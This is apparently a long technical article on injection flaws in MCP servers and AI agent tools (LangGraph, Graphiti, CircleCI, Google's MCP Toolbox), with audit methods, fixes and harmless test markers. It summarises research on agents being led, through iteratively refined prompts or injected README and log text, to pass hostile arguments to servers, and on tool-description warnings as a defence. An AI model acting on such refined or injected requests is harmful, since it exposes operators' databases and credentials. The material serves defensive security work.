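The advisory also overstates the flaw by saying that attackers can run arbitrary SQL. The library code reproduced by the security company SentinelOne calls `cur.execute`, which accepts only one statement, and that statement is a `SELECT` query. An attacker could use an injected key to read other tables in the file, or to add invented rows to the results that the application would treat as genuine checkpoints, but couldn't add a command to delete a table.

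Unlike a column name, this key can be bound. It looks like a name in the application's code, but in the SQL it is part of a quoted string, which is a value position. The library can therefore build the path in Python and send it as a parameter:

```python
predicates.append(
    f"json_extract(CAST(metadata AS TEXT), ?) {operator}")
param_values.extend(["$." + query_key, param_value])
```

`operator` is safe to interpolate as long as the library's own code chooses it. The hostile key now refers to a metadata field that doesn't exist, so the search finds nothing. A key can still use path syntax, in which `user.name` means the field `name` inside `user`, so an application that needs to limit which fields callers can search also needs an allowlist.

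LangGraph's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.0.1 of the `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` package. According to SentinelOne, the developers had to make an equivalent change in a second file, because the library has separate code for asynchronous programs.

### Why keys escape attention

Developers learn to bind values, and a Python dictionary entry has both a key and a value. The vulnerable loop names these `query_key` and `query_value` and binds only the second. A reviewer who sees a question mark in the SQL and a matching entry in the parameter list could easily conclude that the whole query is parameterised.

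Keys also tend to be constants. In most programs a developer writes `{"user": user_id}`, where only the value varies, and tests follow the same pattern. The library receives an ordinary dictionary, which doesn't record whether a developer or a stranger chose the key.

In LangGraph, the application normally sets the filter keys. The program around the model saves and searches checkpoints, and `SqliteSaver` is not a tool that an agent can call. OSV's example of a vulnerable application is a web endpoint that lets the user choose which field to filter on. Customers of LangSmith Deployment, a hosting service for LangGraph agents, were unaffected because they can't configure their own checkpoint storage.

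If a developer wrapped the history search in a tool with a parameter such as `filter: dict`, the model would write the whole JSON object, including the keys. A schema that specifies only `"type": "object"` accepts any key. A safer tool has one parameter for the field, with an enumeration of permitted names, and another for the value.

The advisory suggests that the flaw may not give attackers any new access, because users who can choose filter keys can probably query the checkpoint database already. That is plausible for an administrator's tool, but less so for the web endpoint in the advisory's example, where users have access to a search form and not to the database. The advisory also says that injection could defeat filters that keep users' data apart. MITRE's *LangGraph SQLite Checkpoint is vulnerable to SQL Injection via metadata filter key* (2025) gives a severity of 7.3 and assumes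 local access, which doesn't fit the web example either.

### What the library and the server should each check

The same LangGraph release stopped interpolating `limit`, the maximum number of checkpoints to return. The advisory doesn't count the old code as a vulnerability, because exploiting it would require an application to accept untrusted input and ignore the library's declared type. This is fair for a parameter declared as an integer. By the same reasoning, a parameter declared as a string should be safe for every string, or its documentation should state clearly that the text will become part of a query.

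The library is also the best place to validate labels. Graphiti used them in node searches, fact searches and saved entities, and many servers can call the same functions. If each server had to validate labels itself, one omission could expose a database.

Python's `LiteralString` type is for text that comes only from the program's own source code, and Zep's search code already used it for the group condition in two functions. If the function that runs queries had accepted only that type, a type checker would have flagged the joined labels. The developers would need to review a few exceptions, such as numbers that set search depth.

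A server's author still has to decide what the caller may ask for, because the library can't know this. Graphiti's server already holds the entity types that its operator configured, so it could compare them with the agent's list:

```python
known = set(graphiti_service.entity_types or {})
if set(entity_types or []) - known:
    return ErrorResponse(
        error=f"Unknown entity type. Choose from: {sorted(known)}")
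```

This check would have blocked hostile labels from `search_nodes` even with the vulnerable library. It would also stop agents from filtering by a type that the operator had removed from the configuration, even if old memories still had that label.

Another Graphiti-based server on Glama shows why both checks matter. It restricts callers to an allowlist of group IDs, which Graphiti's own server doesn't do, but copies the caller's `entity` argument into `node_labels` unchecked. With Graphiti 0.28.1 or earlier, a malicious `entity` value could bypass the allowlist.

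An operator of such a server may not find the problem by searching for the server's name, because the advisory lists the package `graphiti-core`. Updating the server may not update the library either, if the server pins an older version, so the operator has to check which version of the library is installed. Searching for the entity type `expert-Validation` is a harmless further test. If the error comes from the database instead of the library, the label is still reaching the query text.

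## How common the flaw is and whether the model stops it

An advisory explains a flaw in one server but doesn't show how many other servers have it. In 2026 several research teams tried to count such flaws. Two of the teams also tested whether the language model that writes the arguments can stop an attack before it reaches the server.

### What the public reports contain

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected 100 popular MCP servers from GitHub, with 1,856 tools in total. They found 53 publicly reported flaws, 35 in the US National Vulnerability Database and another 18 on the 100 projects' issue pages. These flaws affected 45 servers.

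Command injection accounted for 27 of the 53 cases. Another 9 were path traversal flaws, in which a file path leads outside the folder that a tool is meant to use. Only 2 were SQL injection. In 40 of the cases, the attack happens when a client calls a tool, which is when the model's arguments reach the server. In the other 13, it happens earlier, while the client is registering the server's tools.

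He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, also collected MCP flaws from the CVE catalogue. Their 24 flaws include 7 of command injection, and they have no category for SQL injection. Both teams searched almost the same records, up to February 2026, and each started with nearly 120 entries. Shi and colleagues kept 35 flaws in servers, while He and colleagues kept 11 in servers and 13 in clients and development libraries. Much of the gap is probably because He and colleagues discarded any record that had incomplete details or didn't explicitly connect MCP with AI.

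Neither collection is a random sample, because each includes only flaws that somebody looked for, recognised and published. Both searches also ended before the advisories for the Azure and Dynatrace servers and for both MySQL servers came out.

The small number of SQL flaws also reflects how few servers use SQL databases. Ma and colleagues found only 272 among 10,862 listed servers, or 2.5%. SQL injection makes up 3.8% of the flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. Two cases are too few for a comparison, but they give no reason to think that servers using SQL are safer than others. Some of these servers also run whole queries by design, which nobody would report as injection. More servers are open to command injection, which can occur wherever a server passes arguments to a command-line program through a shell.

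### A search of 39,884 repositories

In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for new flaws instead of counting old ones. Their VIPER-MCP system first analyses a server's source code for paths from a tool parameter to a dangerous function, such as one that starts a shell. It then runs the server and has an agent try to exploit each path, while a monitor records what reaches the dangerous function.

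The team ran the system on 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. A flaw counted only if the agent called the right tool, the hostile value reached the dangerous function and the attack had a visible effect. By the time of the paper, 67 of the flaws had CVE numbers.

Dividing 106 by 39,884 gives about 0.3%, but this is a lower bound, not an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable. The system looks only for command injection, path traversal and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests to an address the attacker chooses. It doesn't look for SQL injection. It covers only servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and it has to start each one in isolation. This often fails if the server depends on an outside service, so a server that needs a live database could easily be left out.

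Sun and colleagues also tested their system on 130 servers with confirmed flaws. It found a working attack for 120 of them, a miss rate of 7.7%. However, the system itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. The 10 misses are probably all among the other 63, because Sun and colleagues attribute them to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't cover, such as SQL injection. The miss rate on those 63 servers would then be about 16%.

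Large searches like this also affect which flaws appear in the public record. The 67 new CVE numbers outnumber all the flaws that Shi and colleagues had collected. Anyone who repeats their count will find many command injection and path traversal flaws, partly because VIPER-MCP was built to find them.

### Scanner reports and live tests

SQL injection makes up a larger share in studies that count scanner alerts. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 222 Python servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. The scanners produced 15,962 findings, and SQL injection was the fifth most common type, with roughly 1,070 (6.7%).

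Nobody confirmed that those findings were exploitable. One of the scanners used 54 search rules that an AI model had drafted. Kumar and colleagues describe checking that the rules ran reliably, but don't describe checking that their matches were correct. A scanner may also flag safe interpolation, such as a query that takes its table name from a dictionary in the code. The 6.7% therefore reflects unconfirmed scanner reports and can't be compared directly with 2 flaws out of 53.

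In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scanner that produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers. They tried to reproduce a sample of 150 reports from 100 servers by hand and succeeded with 124, or 83%. The reports mix command execution with problems such as overly broad file access, so these figures don't give a rate for injection alone. Zha and colleagues also say that the reports don't measure how common confirmed vulnerabilities are.

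Some of the reports involve two tools that are dangerous only together. In one example, a tool runs shell commands but rejects any that contain forbidden words such as `rm`, which deletes files. A second tool on the same server writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a script that contains the forbidden command, then use the first to run it. A review of each tool separately could miss this, although the underlying mistake is the familiar one of checking a command's text instead of limiting what the command can do.

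Live testing comes closest to showing what an attacker would find. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) sent tool calls to 414 servers on the public internet without a model. The tests flagged 38 of them, about 9%, for passing arguments unsafely into shell commands or SQL queries. One published case was SQL injection in a document search server. Its tool pasted the search text into an SQLite query, and search text containing an always-true condition, like the one in the `get_stock` example, produced a much larger response than a normal search.

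The 9% figure should also be read with caution. Padilla worked alone and treats the counts for each category as estimates, because the tests rely on indirect signs such as response times. The sample leaves out servers that run on a user's own machine, which may make up the majority of servers.

These studies support the claim that command injection is the most frequently reported flaw in MCP servers, and that some servers in use build SQL by pasting parameter values into the query. None of them establishes what share of database servers have an injection flaw. Estimating that would require a random sample of servers that build queries, with someone checking each one by hand.

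### How long repairs take

Shi and colleagues collected 53 flaws, and maintainers had tried to fix 41 of them. The average time from public report to repair was 37.3 days. The other 12 flaws were still unrepaired when the study ended and had been public for an average of 92.3 days. If maintainers had repaired all 12 on the last day, the overall average would have been about 50 days.

Users often wait longer than this, because the study measures the time until a fix appears in the source code, not in a release. For example, the Azure server's patch had not reached a packaged release more than three months after disclosure. The measured time also starts at the first public report, so it excludes any time a maintainer spent on a private one.

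Repairs changed an average of 203.6 lines in 3.3 files, compared with two lines for the `get_stock` fix. A few large rewrites may have raised the average, and some commits may include tests or unrelated work. Maintainers replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation in 19 cases, cleaned or checked the input in 17, removed the feature in 3, and isolated it in 2.

Four of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. Shi and colleagues don't break these down by type of repair, but they describe one patch that shows how a partial fix can fail. A server that converts web pages to text had let callers fetch private addresses on its own network. The patch added a filter for such addresses, but a user soon pointed out that every known way around the library it relied on also worked against the filter. Sun and colleagues consider argument lists a better repair than allowlists and path checks.

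### What agents do with odd arguments

A model doesn't always copy a value exactly into a tool argument. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the attack replaced the project number in a web address argument with something else, and the agent "corrected" it to an ordinary number. In another test, the agent escaped the quotation marks and semicolons in a strange file path, so the server received a harmless string.

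This tidying blocked the first attempts, but the system kept rewording its requests in response to what the agent had done, and within eight rounds both values reached the server intact. An attacker who can try repeatedly, or can practise on a private copy of the same agent and server, can refine requests in the same way.

Tidying can also break ordinary queries. If a server binds its arguments correctly and the agent doubles the apostrophe in `McDonald's`, the database searches for a name with two apostrophes and finds nothing. A server's developer can't predict which values an agent will alter, so the code shouldn't rely on the agent either to escape values or to leave them unchanged.

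### Refusing to write an attack and refusing to carry it out

Sun and colleagues tested five models in two separate roles. One model wrote and refined the attacks, and another acted as the agent that received them and called the tools. The table gives the number of servers, out of 130, on which at least one attack worked:

| Model acting as the agent | Attacks by GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks by Llama-3.3-70B | Attacks by GLM-4-32B | Attacks by Qwen3-235B | Attacks by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
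|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83 | 72 | 73 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84 | 70 | 71 | 20 | 2 |
| GLM-4-32B | 86 | 77 | 72 | 26 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86 | 80 | 74 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost useless for writing attacks, which Sun and colleagues attribute to refusals caused by its safety training. As the agent, it offered little protection. Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini worked on 83 servers with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and on 84 to 88 with the other models. The four models that did write attacks had a combined 250 successes against Claude Haiku 4.5, 245 against GPT-5.4-mini and 261 to 269 against each of the other three.

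If one model refuses to write an attack, the attacker can use another or write it by hand. Only the behaviour of the agent, which the operator chooses, can protect the server. The choice of model for the agent made a difference of a few servers out of 130.

The two tasks also look different to a model. The writing task openly asks for an attack on a particular tool, whereas the agent receives a request that the system has refined until it resembles ordinary work. This may be why a model that recognises the writing task as harmful will still carry out the agent's task.

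The five agents may have refused attacks at different rates, because the table counts servers rather than attempts. An agent that refused nine requests out of ten could score the same as one that refused none. The attacks also came as direct requests from the user. An agent might be more likely to refuse the same text in a web page or an email, and newer models may refuse more often in general. The count of servers is still the relevant one for a server's author, since a single successful call can be enough to delete a table or steal a password.

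### Warnings in tool descriptions

Shi and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result by changing what the agent reads. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions in their sample contained any security guidance. Their system, SpellSmith, adds some without changing the server's code, in three steps:

1. It reads a tool's name, description and schema and estimates which parameters could carry an attack, and of what kind.
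2. It rewrites the description to name the risky parameters and the likely flaws, and to state which requests the model should refuse.
3. Before each call, it asks the model to reconsider whether the request is within the tool's purpose and whether the arguments look dangerous.

The team tested this with 792 malicious prompts based on the flaws they had collected, using GPT-4o as the agent. They tried several kinds of description, including a deliberately wrong one that warned of a flaw the tool didn't have. These are the shares of attack attempts that succeeded:

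| Tool description | Without the reflection step | With the reflection step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about injection and similar flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw that SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. The reflection step produced most of the improvement, cutting the success rate to 2.19% even with the original descriptions.

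A server's author can't rely on reflection, because it happens in the client. A server can send a better description to every client that connects, but it can't make the client reconsider each call. The author can affect only the results in the first column of the table, where at best about one attack in fifteen still got through.

The wrong warnings worked better than a correct but general warning, and nearly as well as the right one. If the warnings worked by informing GPT-4o about each flaw, a false one should have helped much less. They may instead have made the model more cautious about requests in general.

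A more suspicious model might also refuse honest requests, but the experiment couldn't detect that because all 792 prompts were malicious. A system that refused every call would have scored a perfect 0%. Honest requests can easily look odd, such as when a user looks up the name O'Brien, searches a log for a line of SQL or opens a file whose name contains a semicolon. Before relying on such warnings, an operator should run the same normal requests with and without them and compare the refusals.

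Shi and colleagues varied their prompts with ten known techniques for getting around a model's safety training, but they didn't revise a prompt after SpellSmith had blocked it. Their introduction mentions a test of robustness against adversarial attacks, but the results don't include one. Sun and colleagues' attacks became effective by adapting to each refusal, so running their system against SpellSmith would be the obvious next experiment, but neither paper reports doing this.

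GPT-4o, an older model, was the only one tested. A newer model might follow the warnings more reliably or need them less, and it might respond differently to attacks that GPT-4o recognised.

Shi and colleagues argue that their approach is about as effective as repairing the code and takes much less work. The two results are hard to compare because the 0.04% is a share of attack attempts, while the 4 failures out of 41 repairs are a share of flaws. A correctly bound parameter stops every injection through that value, including unknown kinds, whereas a warning lowers the chance that a particular model will send one.

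Descriptions and reflection are still worth using when nobody can fix the server soon, such as in the weeks before a patch or when the server is archived, like Anthropic's SQLite demonstration. They may also prevent some accidental errors, since a clear description makes the model less likely to put a company's name in a field meant for a ticker symbol.

### Callers that don't use a model

Everything in the last three sections applies only when the attacker reaches the server through a model. He and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit flaws in a server's code directly, without a language model. Padilla's tests did this. A program that sends its own `tools/call` messages does not interpret the tool descriptions as instructions and has no reflection step.

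Many servers accept such messages from anyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, put online without a login by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

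Requiring a login keeps strangers from using that route only if the login works. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a common system for logging in and granting access, and found at least one flaw in every login process. An operator therefore can't assume that every call comes from a cautious model, or even from an authorised user.

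## Checking every interpolated value, with the CircleCI server as an example

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software companies. Its official MCP server, with more than 142,000 downloads a month, lets a coding agent start builds and read their logs. In 2026 the security company Pluto Security found an injection flaw in this server by reading each tool's input schema, looking for strings with no restrictions and following them through the code to see where they ended up. Developers can check their own servers the same way.

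### A filename in a build script

The server's `run_evaluation_tests` tool tests prompt templates, which are reusable instructions for a language model. The caller supplies a list of files, each with a name and some content. The schema declared `fileName` as a plain string, and the server inserted it into a shell script. In shortened form, the template was:

```sh
echo "${file.base64GzippedContent}" | base64 -d | gzip -d \
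  | sudo tee /prompts/${file.fileName} > /dev/null
python eval.py ${file.fileName}
```

The first command writes the content to a file and the second tests it. The content is safe because the server encodes it in Base64, whose letters, digits and few symbols have no special meaning inside double quotes. But the server put the file name into both commands unchanged. If a caller named a file `x.yml; date; #`, the shell would write `x.yml`, run `date` and ignore the rest of the line as a comment. The gh-aw code had a similar flaw, in that it escaped a title but not the ID next to it.

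The MCP server puts this script into a YAML file describing a build, then sends the file to CircleCI by calling `runPipeline`. CircleCI's machines then run the script, with access to the build's passwords and tokens. A reviewer who searched the server's code only for `exec` and similar functions would have missed the flaw, because the server doesn't run the script itself.

Pluto Security demonstrated the flaw without running an injected command. The researchers set up a web server that imitated CircleCI's API and connected the published version 0.15.1 of the CircleCI server to it with a fake token. The fake API answered the CircleCI server's two preliminary requests and saved the build file instead of running it. The saved file contained the injected text word for word.

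The flaw's severity score is 10.0 out of 10, largely because callers could use the server without logging in. In remote mode, the server required a token from callers only if the operator had set `REQUIRE_REQUEST_TOKEN` to `true`. Otherwise, it used its own CircleCI token for anyone who could reach it. The setup guide presented this as an interim arrangement for teams.

A CircleCI support page describes the server as designed for local use only and warns that callers in remote mode can use tools that start builds with a configuration they supply. An attacker who could reach an open server may therefore not have needed the filename injection. The injection would be more useful to an attacker on a developer's own machine if the client runs `run_evaluation_tests` without approval but asks before starting other builds. A prompt injection in a README file or a build log could then supply the malicious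 filename.

CircleCI fixed the flaw in version 0.16.1, released on 9 June 2026. That version requires a token by default, puts single quotes around the name in both commands, and restricts the name in the schema:

```typescript
fileName: z.string().regex(/^[A-Za-z0-9._-]+$/)
```

The pattern would stop the shell injection even without the quotes, because it excludes spaces, semicolons and dollar signs. It also excludes slashes, which could take the file outside its folder, and line breaks, which could end the script early and add settings to the YAML file. It allows a name that starts with a dash, which `eval.py` might read as an option. Requiring the name to start with a letter or digit would prevent that.

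Pluto Security found a second flaw, which let any web page the developer visited send requests to a server on the developer's machine. This flaw remained in version 0.16.1 and was fixed in 0.17.0. CircleCI's *Security notice and deprecation* recommends 0.19.0, in response to another advisory.

### The audit, step by step

The same approach works for any service an agent can reach:

1. List the entries, which are the places where text from outside the code comes in. Besides tool arguments, they include resource addresses, list elements, dictionary keys and stored data that the service reads back.
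2. List the sinks. Search for database calls and shell functions, then for calls that send a query, script or configuration to another system, as `runPipeline` does.
3. Trace each value from its entry to its sink, through helper functions and libraries. If a value appears twice in the finished text, check both places.
4. Mark the value's position and the grammars that parse it, in order. CircleCI's `fileName` went through YAML, then the shell, then the option rules of `eval.py`.
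5. Choose the repair. Bind the value if the grammar allows it, and otherwise use an allowlist. Use an escaping function only if neither is possible. If the value is in a structure position, let the caller choose from options written in the code.
6. Test the repair with awkward but harmless input.
7. Limit the rights of the account that runs the finished text.

Reading backwards from the sinks usually saves time, because the reviewer can skip the trace for any sink where the text is a constant. It also finds stored data, which a search that starts from the tool arguments can miss. For example, a customer may have typed a value into a web form months before an agent's call causes the service to paste it into a query.

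### A worked example with four tools

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an agent with four tools. `find_orders` searches a PostgreSQL database, `count_errors` queries a Kusto database, `add_note` calls the shop's GraphQL API, and `search_logs` runs `grep` through a shell. The service offers no resources. These lines build the text for each sink:

```python
SORTS = {"newest": "created DESC", "largest": "total DESC"}

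# find_orders(details: dict, sort: str)
sql = ("SELECT * FROM orders "
       f"WHERE details @> '{json.dumps(details)}' ORDER BY {SORTS[sort]}")

# count_errors(service: str, hours: int)
kql = (f'{settings["error_table"]} | where Service == "{service}" '
       f'and Time > ago({hours}h) | count')

# add_note(order_id: str, text: str)
gql = ('mutation($text: String!) { addNote(order: "' + order_id
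       + '", text: $text) { id } }')

# search_logs(words: str, files: list[str])
cmd = f"grep -F {shlex.quote(words)} {' '.join(files)}"
```

In the first query, `details` is a column of JSON data and `@>` means "contains", so the argument `{"city": "Leeds"}` finds orders from Leeds. `settings` holds values that staff have saved on a web page. The table has one row for each value that the code pastes into text:

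| Entry | Sink | Position | Current handling | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `details` (keys and values) | PostgreSQL | Value | JSON encoding inside single quotes | Looks safe but isn't | Bind the JSON |
| `sort` | PostgreSQL | Structure | Selects an entry in `SORTS` | Safe | None |
| `error_table` (stored setting) | Kusto | Name | None | Unsafe | List check, then `table()` with a declared parameter |
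| `service` | Kusto | Value | Double quotes only | Unsafe | Declared parameter |
| `hours` | Kusto | Value | Enforced integer type | Safe | None, but add a range |
| `order_id` | GraphQL API | Value | Double quotes only | Unsafe | GraphQL variable |
| `words` | Shell, then `grep` | Value | `shlex.quote` | Safe in the shell, but `grep` may read it as an option | Argument list with `--` |
| `files` (each element) | Shell, then `grep` | Value | None | Unsafe | Argument list and allowlist |

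The `text` argument of `add_note` has no row because the code already sends it as a GraphQL variable.

`details` is the easiest value to misjudge because the code JSON-encodes it. JSON encoding escapes double quotation marks and backslashes, but not the single quotation mark that ends a SQL string. A search for orders from King's Lynn would therefore fail with a syntax error, and an attacker could use a single quotation mark to add conditions to the query. GitHub's *Potentially unsafe quoting* describes this mistake in a Go program.

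The stored setting comes from the shop's own database, but its safety still depends on who can edit the settings page and what the page checks before saving. Even if only administrators can edit the setting today, the query has no protection if that changes.

A check can also look adequate but miss commands that the shell will run. VulnCheck's *cli-mcp-server 0.2.5 Command Allowlist Bypass via Shell Substitution* describes a server that compared commands with an allowlist before running them. If shell operators were enabled, a caller could get a forbidden command past the check by putting it inside a permitted one with `$(...)`. An auditor should record a value checked this way as unsafe until the check covers everything the sink's grammar allows.

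The repair for `details` moves the JSON out of the query text:

```python
# before
sql = ("SELECT * FROM orders "
       f"WHERE details @> '{json.dumps(details)}' ORDER BY {SORTS[sort]}")
cur.execute(sql)

# after
sql = ("SELECT * FROM orders "
       f"WHERE details @> %s::jsonb ORDER BY {SORTS[sort]}")
cur.execute(sql, (json.dumps(details),))
```

The JSON encoding stays because PostgreSQL still has to parse the bound value as JSON, and encoding is the right protection for JSON syntax. The keys need no separate fix because they are inside the same bound value, unlike the keys that LangGraph pasted into its SQL.

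The repair for `files` removes the shell, so it deals with `words` as well:

```python
# before
cmd = f"grep -F {shlex.quote(words)} {' '.join(files)}"
subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True, cwd="logs")

# after
names = set(os.listdir("logs"))
if not files or set(files) - names:
    raise ValueError(f"Choose one or more of: {sorted(names)}")
subprocess.run(["grep", "-F", "--", words, *files], cwd="logs")
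```

An argument list alone would stop the shell injection, but a caller could still request `../passwords.txt`. The allowlist prevents that by accepting only names in the log folder. The code also rejects an empty list of file names, because `grep` would otherwise wait for text from standard input.

The last step is to limit each account's permissions. The PostgreSQL account needs to read `orders` and the settings, but not change them. The Kusto account needs read access to one database, and the API token should allow only the creation of new notes. The operating-system user that runs the server should be able to read the log folder but not other services' files.

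A broader credential lets an attacker do more damage. The CircleCI server's token can start builds, roll back releases and read logs, and a build may have access to deployment tokens of its own. Pluto Security recommends a separate token for each developer. If developers share one, CircleCI's audit log lists the same author for every action, which makes an attacker's builds harder to identify.

### Tests with harmless markers

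A test shouldn't need a command that deletes anything. The tester can replace the sink with a stand-in that records the finished text, as Pluto Security did with its imitation API. The tester then calls the tool twice, first with an ordinary argument and then with a marker, a harmless string containing characters that are special in the grammar.

If the code binds the value, the recorded query text is identical both times. This is the best result, and checking it takes a simple comparison. If the value has to appear in the text, the test can parse both versions and compare their structure. This test of `find_orders` does both:

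```python
from pglast.parser import fingerprint

def test_details_stays_data():
    usual = record_sql(details={"city": "Leeds"}, sort="newest")
    marked = record_sql(details={"city": "a' || 'b"}, sort="newest")
    assert usual == marked or fingerprint(usual) == fingerprint(marked)
```

The tester writes `record_sql`, which calls the tool with a stand-in for the database cursor and returns the SQL. `pglast` is a Python library built on PostgreSQL's parser, and its `fingerprint` function gives the same result for queries that differ only in their data.

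The marker here is `a' || 'b`. In SQL, `||` joins two strings, so the marker would do no harm even if it reached a real database. With the old code, the marker's first quotation mark ends the developer's string, and `||` becomes an operator. The query is still valid SQL, so a test that checked only for syntax errors would pass. This test fails because the extra operator makes the fingerprints differ. With the repaired code, the two query texts are identical, so the test passes without parsing anything.

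A test of a quoted table name has to compare the kinds and order of the parts around the name and ignore the name itself, since that legitimately changes. It should use the database's own parser or a close copy. Some servers apply the same idea to live queries. For example, Glama's *SqlAugur*, a server for Microsoft's SQL Server, parses every query with Microsoft's own parser before running it.

To test a shell command that runs `grep`, the tester can put a small program with the same name ahead of the real one on the search path and have it print its arguments. If the tester uses `a b $HOME` as the marker, the program should print it unchanged, as one argument. The code is broken if the program prints several arguments or a folder name in place of `$HOME`.

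Tests also need unusual but valid input. A database server's test suite on Glama checks that the server returns an error for column names such as `id--comment` and `col name`, and that it accepts `_private` and `table$special` as table names. The tests for valid names guard against a validator so strict that developers switch it off.

For the first list, the test accepts any error, so it would pass even if the hostile name reached the database and caused a syntax error there. The token-optimizer server likewise returned an error after running an injected command. A test of a refusal should therefore also check that the stand-in sink received nothing.

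### What automatic tools find and miss

Taint analysis automates the tracing step. It marks certain inputs as untrusted, follows them through assignments and function calls, and raises an alert if one reaches a listed sink without passing through a recognised safeguard. GitHub's CodeQL, a widely used tool for this, lets researchers write their own queries about a program's code.

VIPER-MCP, the flaw-finding system from Sun and colleagues, uses CodeQL for its first stage. They wrote 1,232 lines of custom queries to describe how MCP servers receive arguments and which functions are dangerous. These dangerous functions, or sinks, number 93 for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python. The basic alerts gave only a file, so a second set of queries identified the tool that contained each flaw. This static stage took an average of 83 seconds per server, compared with about 13 and a half minutes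 for the stage that tried to exploit the reported flaws.

The results depend on those lists. CircleCI's `runPipeline` is an ordinary API call, so a search for shell functions would probably not treat it as a sink. Sun and colleagues' queries don't cover query languages, so they would also miss the SQL, KQL and GraphQL flaws in the shop's service. They should flag `files` but would probably not flag `words`, because `shlex.quote` protects against shell injection, though not against injected `grep` options.

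Developers can add sinks for their own database libraries and mark stored data as untrusted so that the analysis follows `error_table`. They may also need to include the source code of libraries. Otherwise, the analysis can lose track of values that pass through a library, as Graphiti's labels did.

A lint rule is simpler. It searches the code for a pattern, such as string formatting in a query or `shell=True`, without working out where the values come from. It is fast enough to run on every change and suits a team that wants all query text to be constant. But it would flag `find_orders` even after the repair, because the line still pastes in `SORTS[sort]`. If the developer silences the warning for that line, the rule won't report an unsafe value that somebody later adds there. Replacing the interpolation with two complete queries, one per sort order, would avoid the exception.

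Flaws are harder to detect from tool descriptions, since a vulnerable tool can have the same description as a safe one. Sun and colleagues tested a Cisco scanner that uses a language model to assess the descriptions and other details about a server. It missed 95 of 130 servers with known flaws and flagged 32 of 130 that two experts had judged free of them. A second scanner, which uses AI agents to probe the running server without seeing its code, missed 83 and flagged 56. VIPER-MCP missed 10 and flagged none of the safe servers, but it had an advantage because it had discovered many of the flaws itself.

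PolicyLayer's *run_evaluation_tests*, a page from a company that sells controls for agents, rates CircleCI's tool as high risk because it accepts a file path, has many parameters and performs an administrator's operation. The rating is sensible and could help an operator decide which calls need approval. But all three reasons apply equally to the repaired version, so an operator can't use the rating to determine whether the injection flaw is still there.

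### Fixed statements in Google's MCP Toolbox

An audit is much shorter if the service can't build query text from arguments in the first place. MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source server from Google, supports this design. The operator writes each tool as a fixed statement with typed parameters, in a configuration file. The `get_stock` tool might look like this:

```yaml
kind: tool
name: get_stock
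type: postgres-sql
source: market
description: Look up a stock by its ticker symbol
statement: SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = $1
parameters:
  - name: symbol
    type: string
    description: Ticker symbol, such as RHAT
```

The operator writes no code that joins strings, and a reviewer can see the complete query at a glance. ScyllaDB's user guide *MCP Toolbox for Databases* explains that ordinary parameters go into a prepared statement.

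Toolbox can also take a parameter's value from the user's verified login instead of from the agent. According to the server's code on Glama, from about November 2025, Toolbox then ignores any value the agent sends for that parameter and refuses the call if the login is missing. A tool that shows customers their own orders can get the customer's ID this way. This leaves one fewer value to audit and stops an agent from requesting someone else's orders, which binding alone can't do.

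Names need a separate feature called template parameters. MCP Toolbox's *mssql-sql*, the documentation for SQL Server tools, gives this example:

```sql
SELECT * FROM {{.tableName}};
```

Toolbox replaces the part in braces with the agent's text before it prepares the statement. The documentation warns that this makes a tool "more vulnerable to SQL injections" and recommends ordinary parameters.

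Version 0.18.0, released in October 2025, added two options for template parameters, `escape` and `allowedValues`. In the code on Glama, both protect less than their names suggest.

The `escape` option puts the name in the operator's choice of quotation marks or brackets, but doesn't escape anything inside. This is the line for square brackets:

```go
return fmt.Sprintf("[%s]", v), nil
```

The name `a]b` becomes `[a]b]`, and SQL Server ends the name at the first closing bracket. SQL Server's own `QUOTENAME` would have produced `[a]]b]`.

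Toolbox treats each entry in the `allowedValues` option as a regular expression, not an exact value, and accepts any argument that contains a match. If the operator lists `stocks`, the tool also accepts `stocks_private`, or a long piece of SQL containing `stocks`. An argument that contains `stocks` and a closing bracket would pass this check and break out of the brackets that the second option adds, even though an operator who sets both options could reasonably consider the tool secure.

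Operators can fix this in the configuration by marking the start and end of each pattern:

```yaml
templateParameters:
  - name: tableName
    type: string
    description: Table to list, either stocks or funds
    allowedValues: ["^stocks$", "^funds$"]
```

The tool now accepts only those two names, and neither contains a character that could end the quoting. A dot in a name needs a backslash before it, because an unescaped dot in a regular expression matches any character. The description should list the permitted names, because the code sends the agent each parameter's type and description but not its allowed values, and the error message doesn't list them either.

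Both options still appear in a later listing of the package on pkg.go.dev, which shows function names and types but not code. Operators can test their version by sending an allowed table name with an extra letter at the end. If the tool tries to read that table instead of rejecting the name, the patterns need `^` and `$`.

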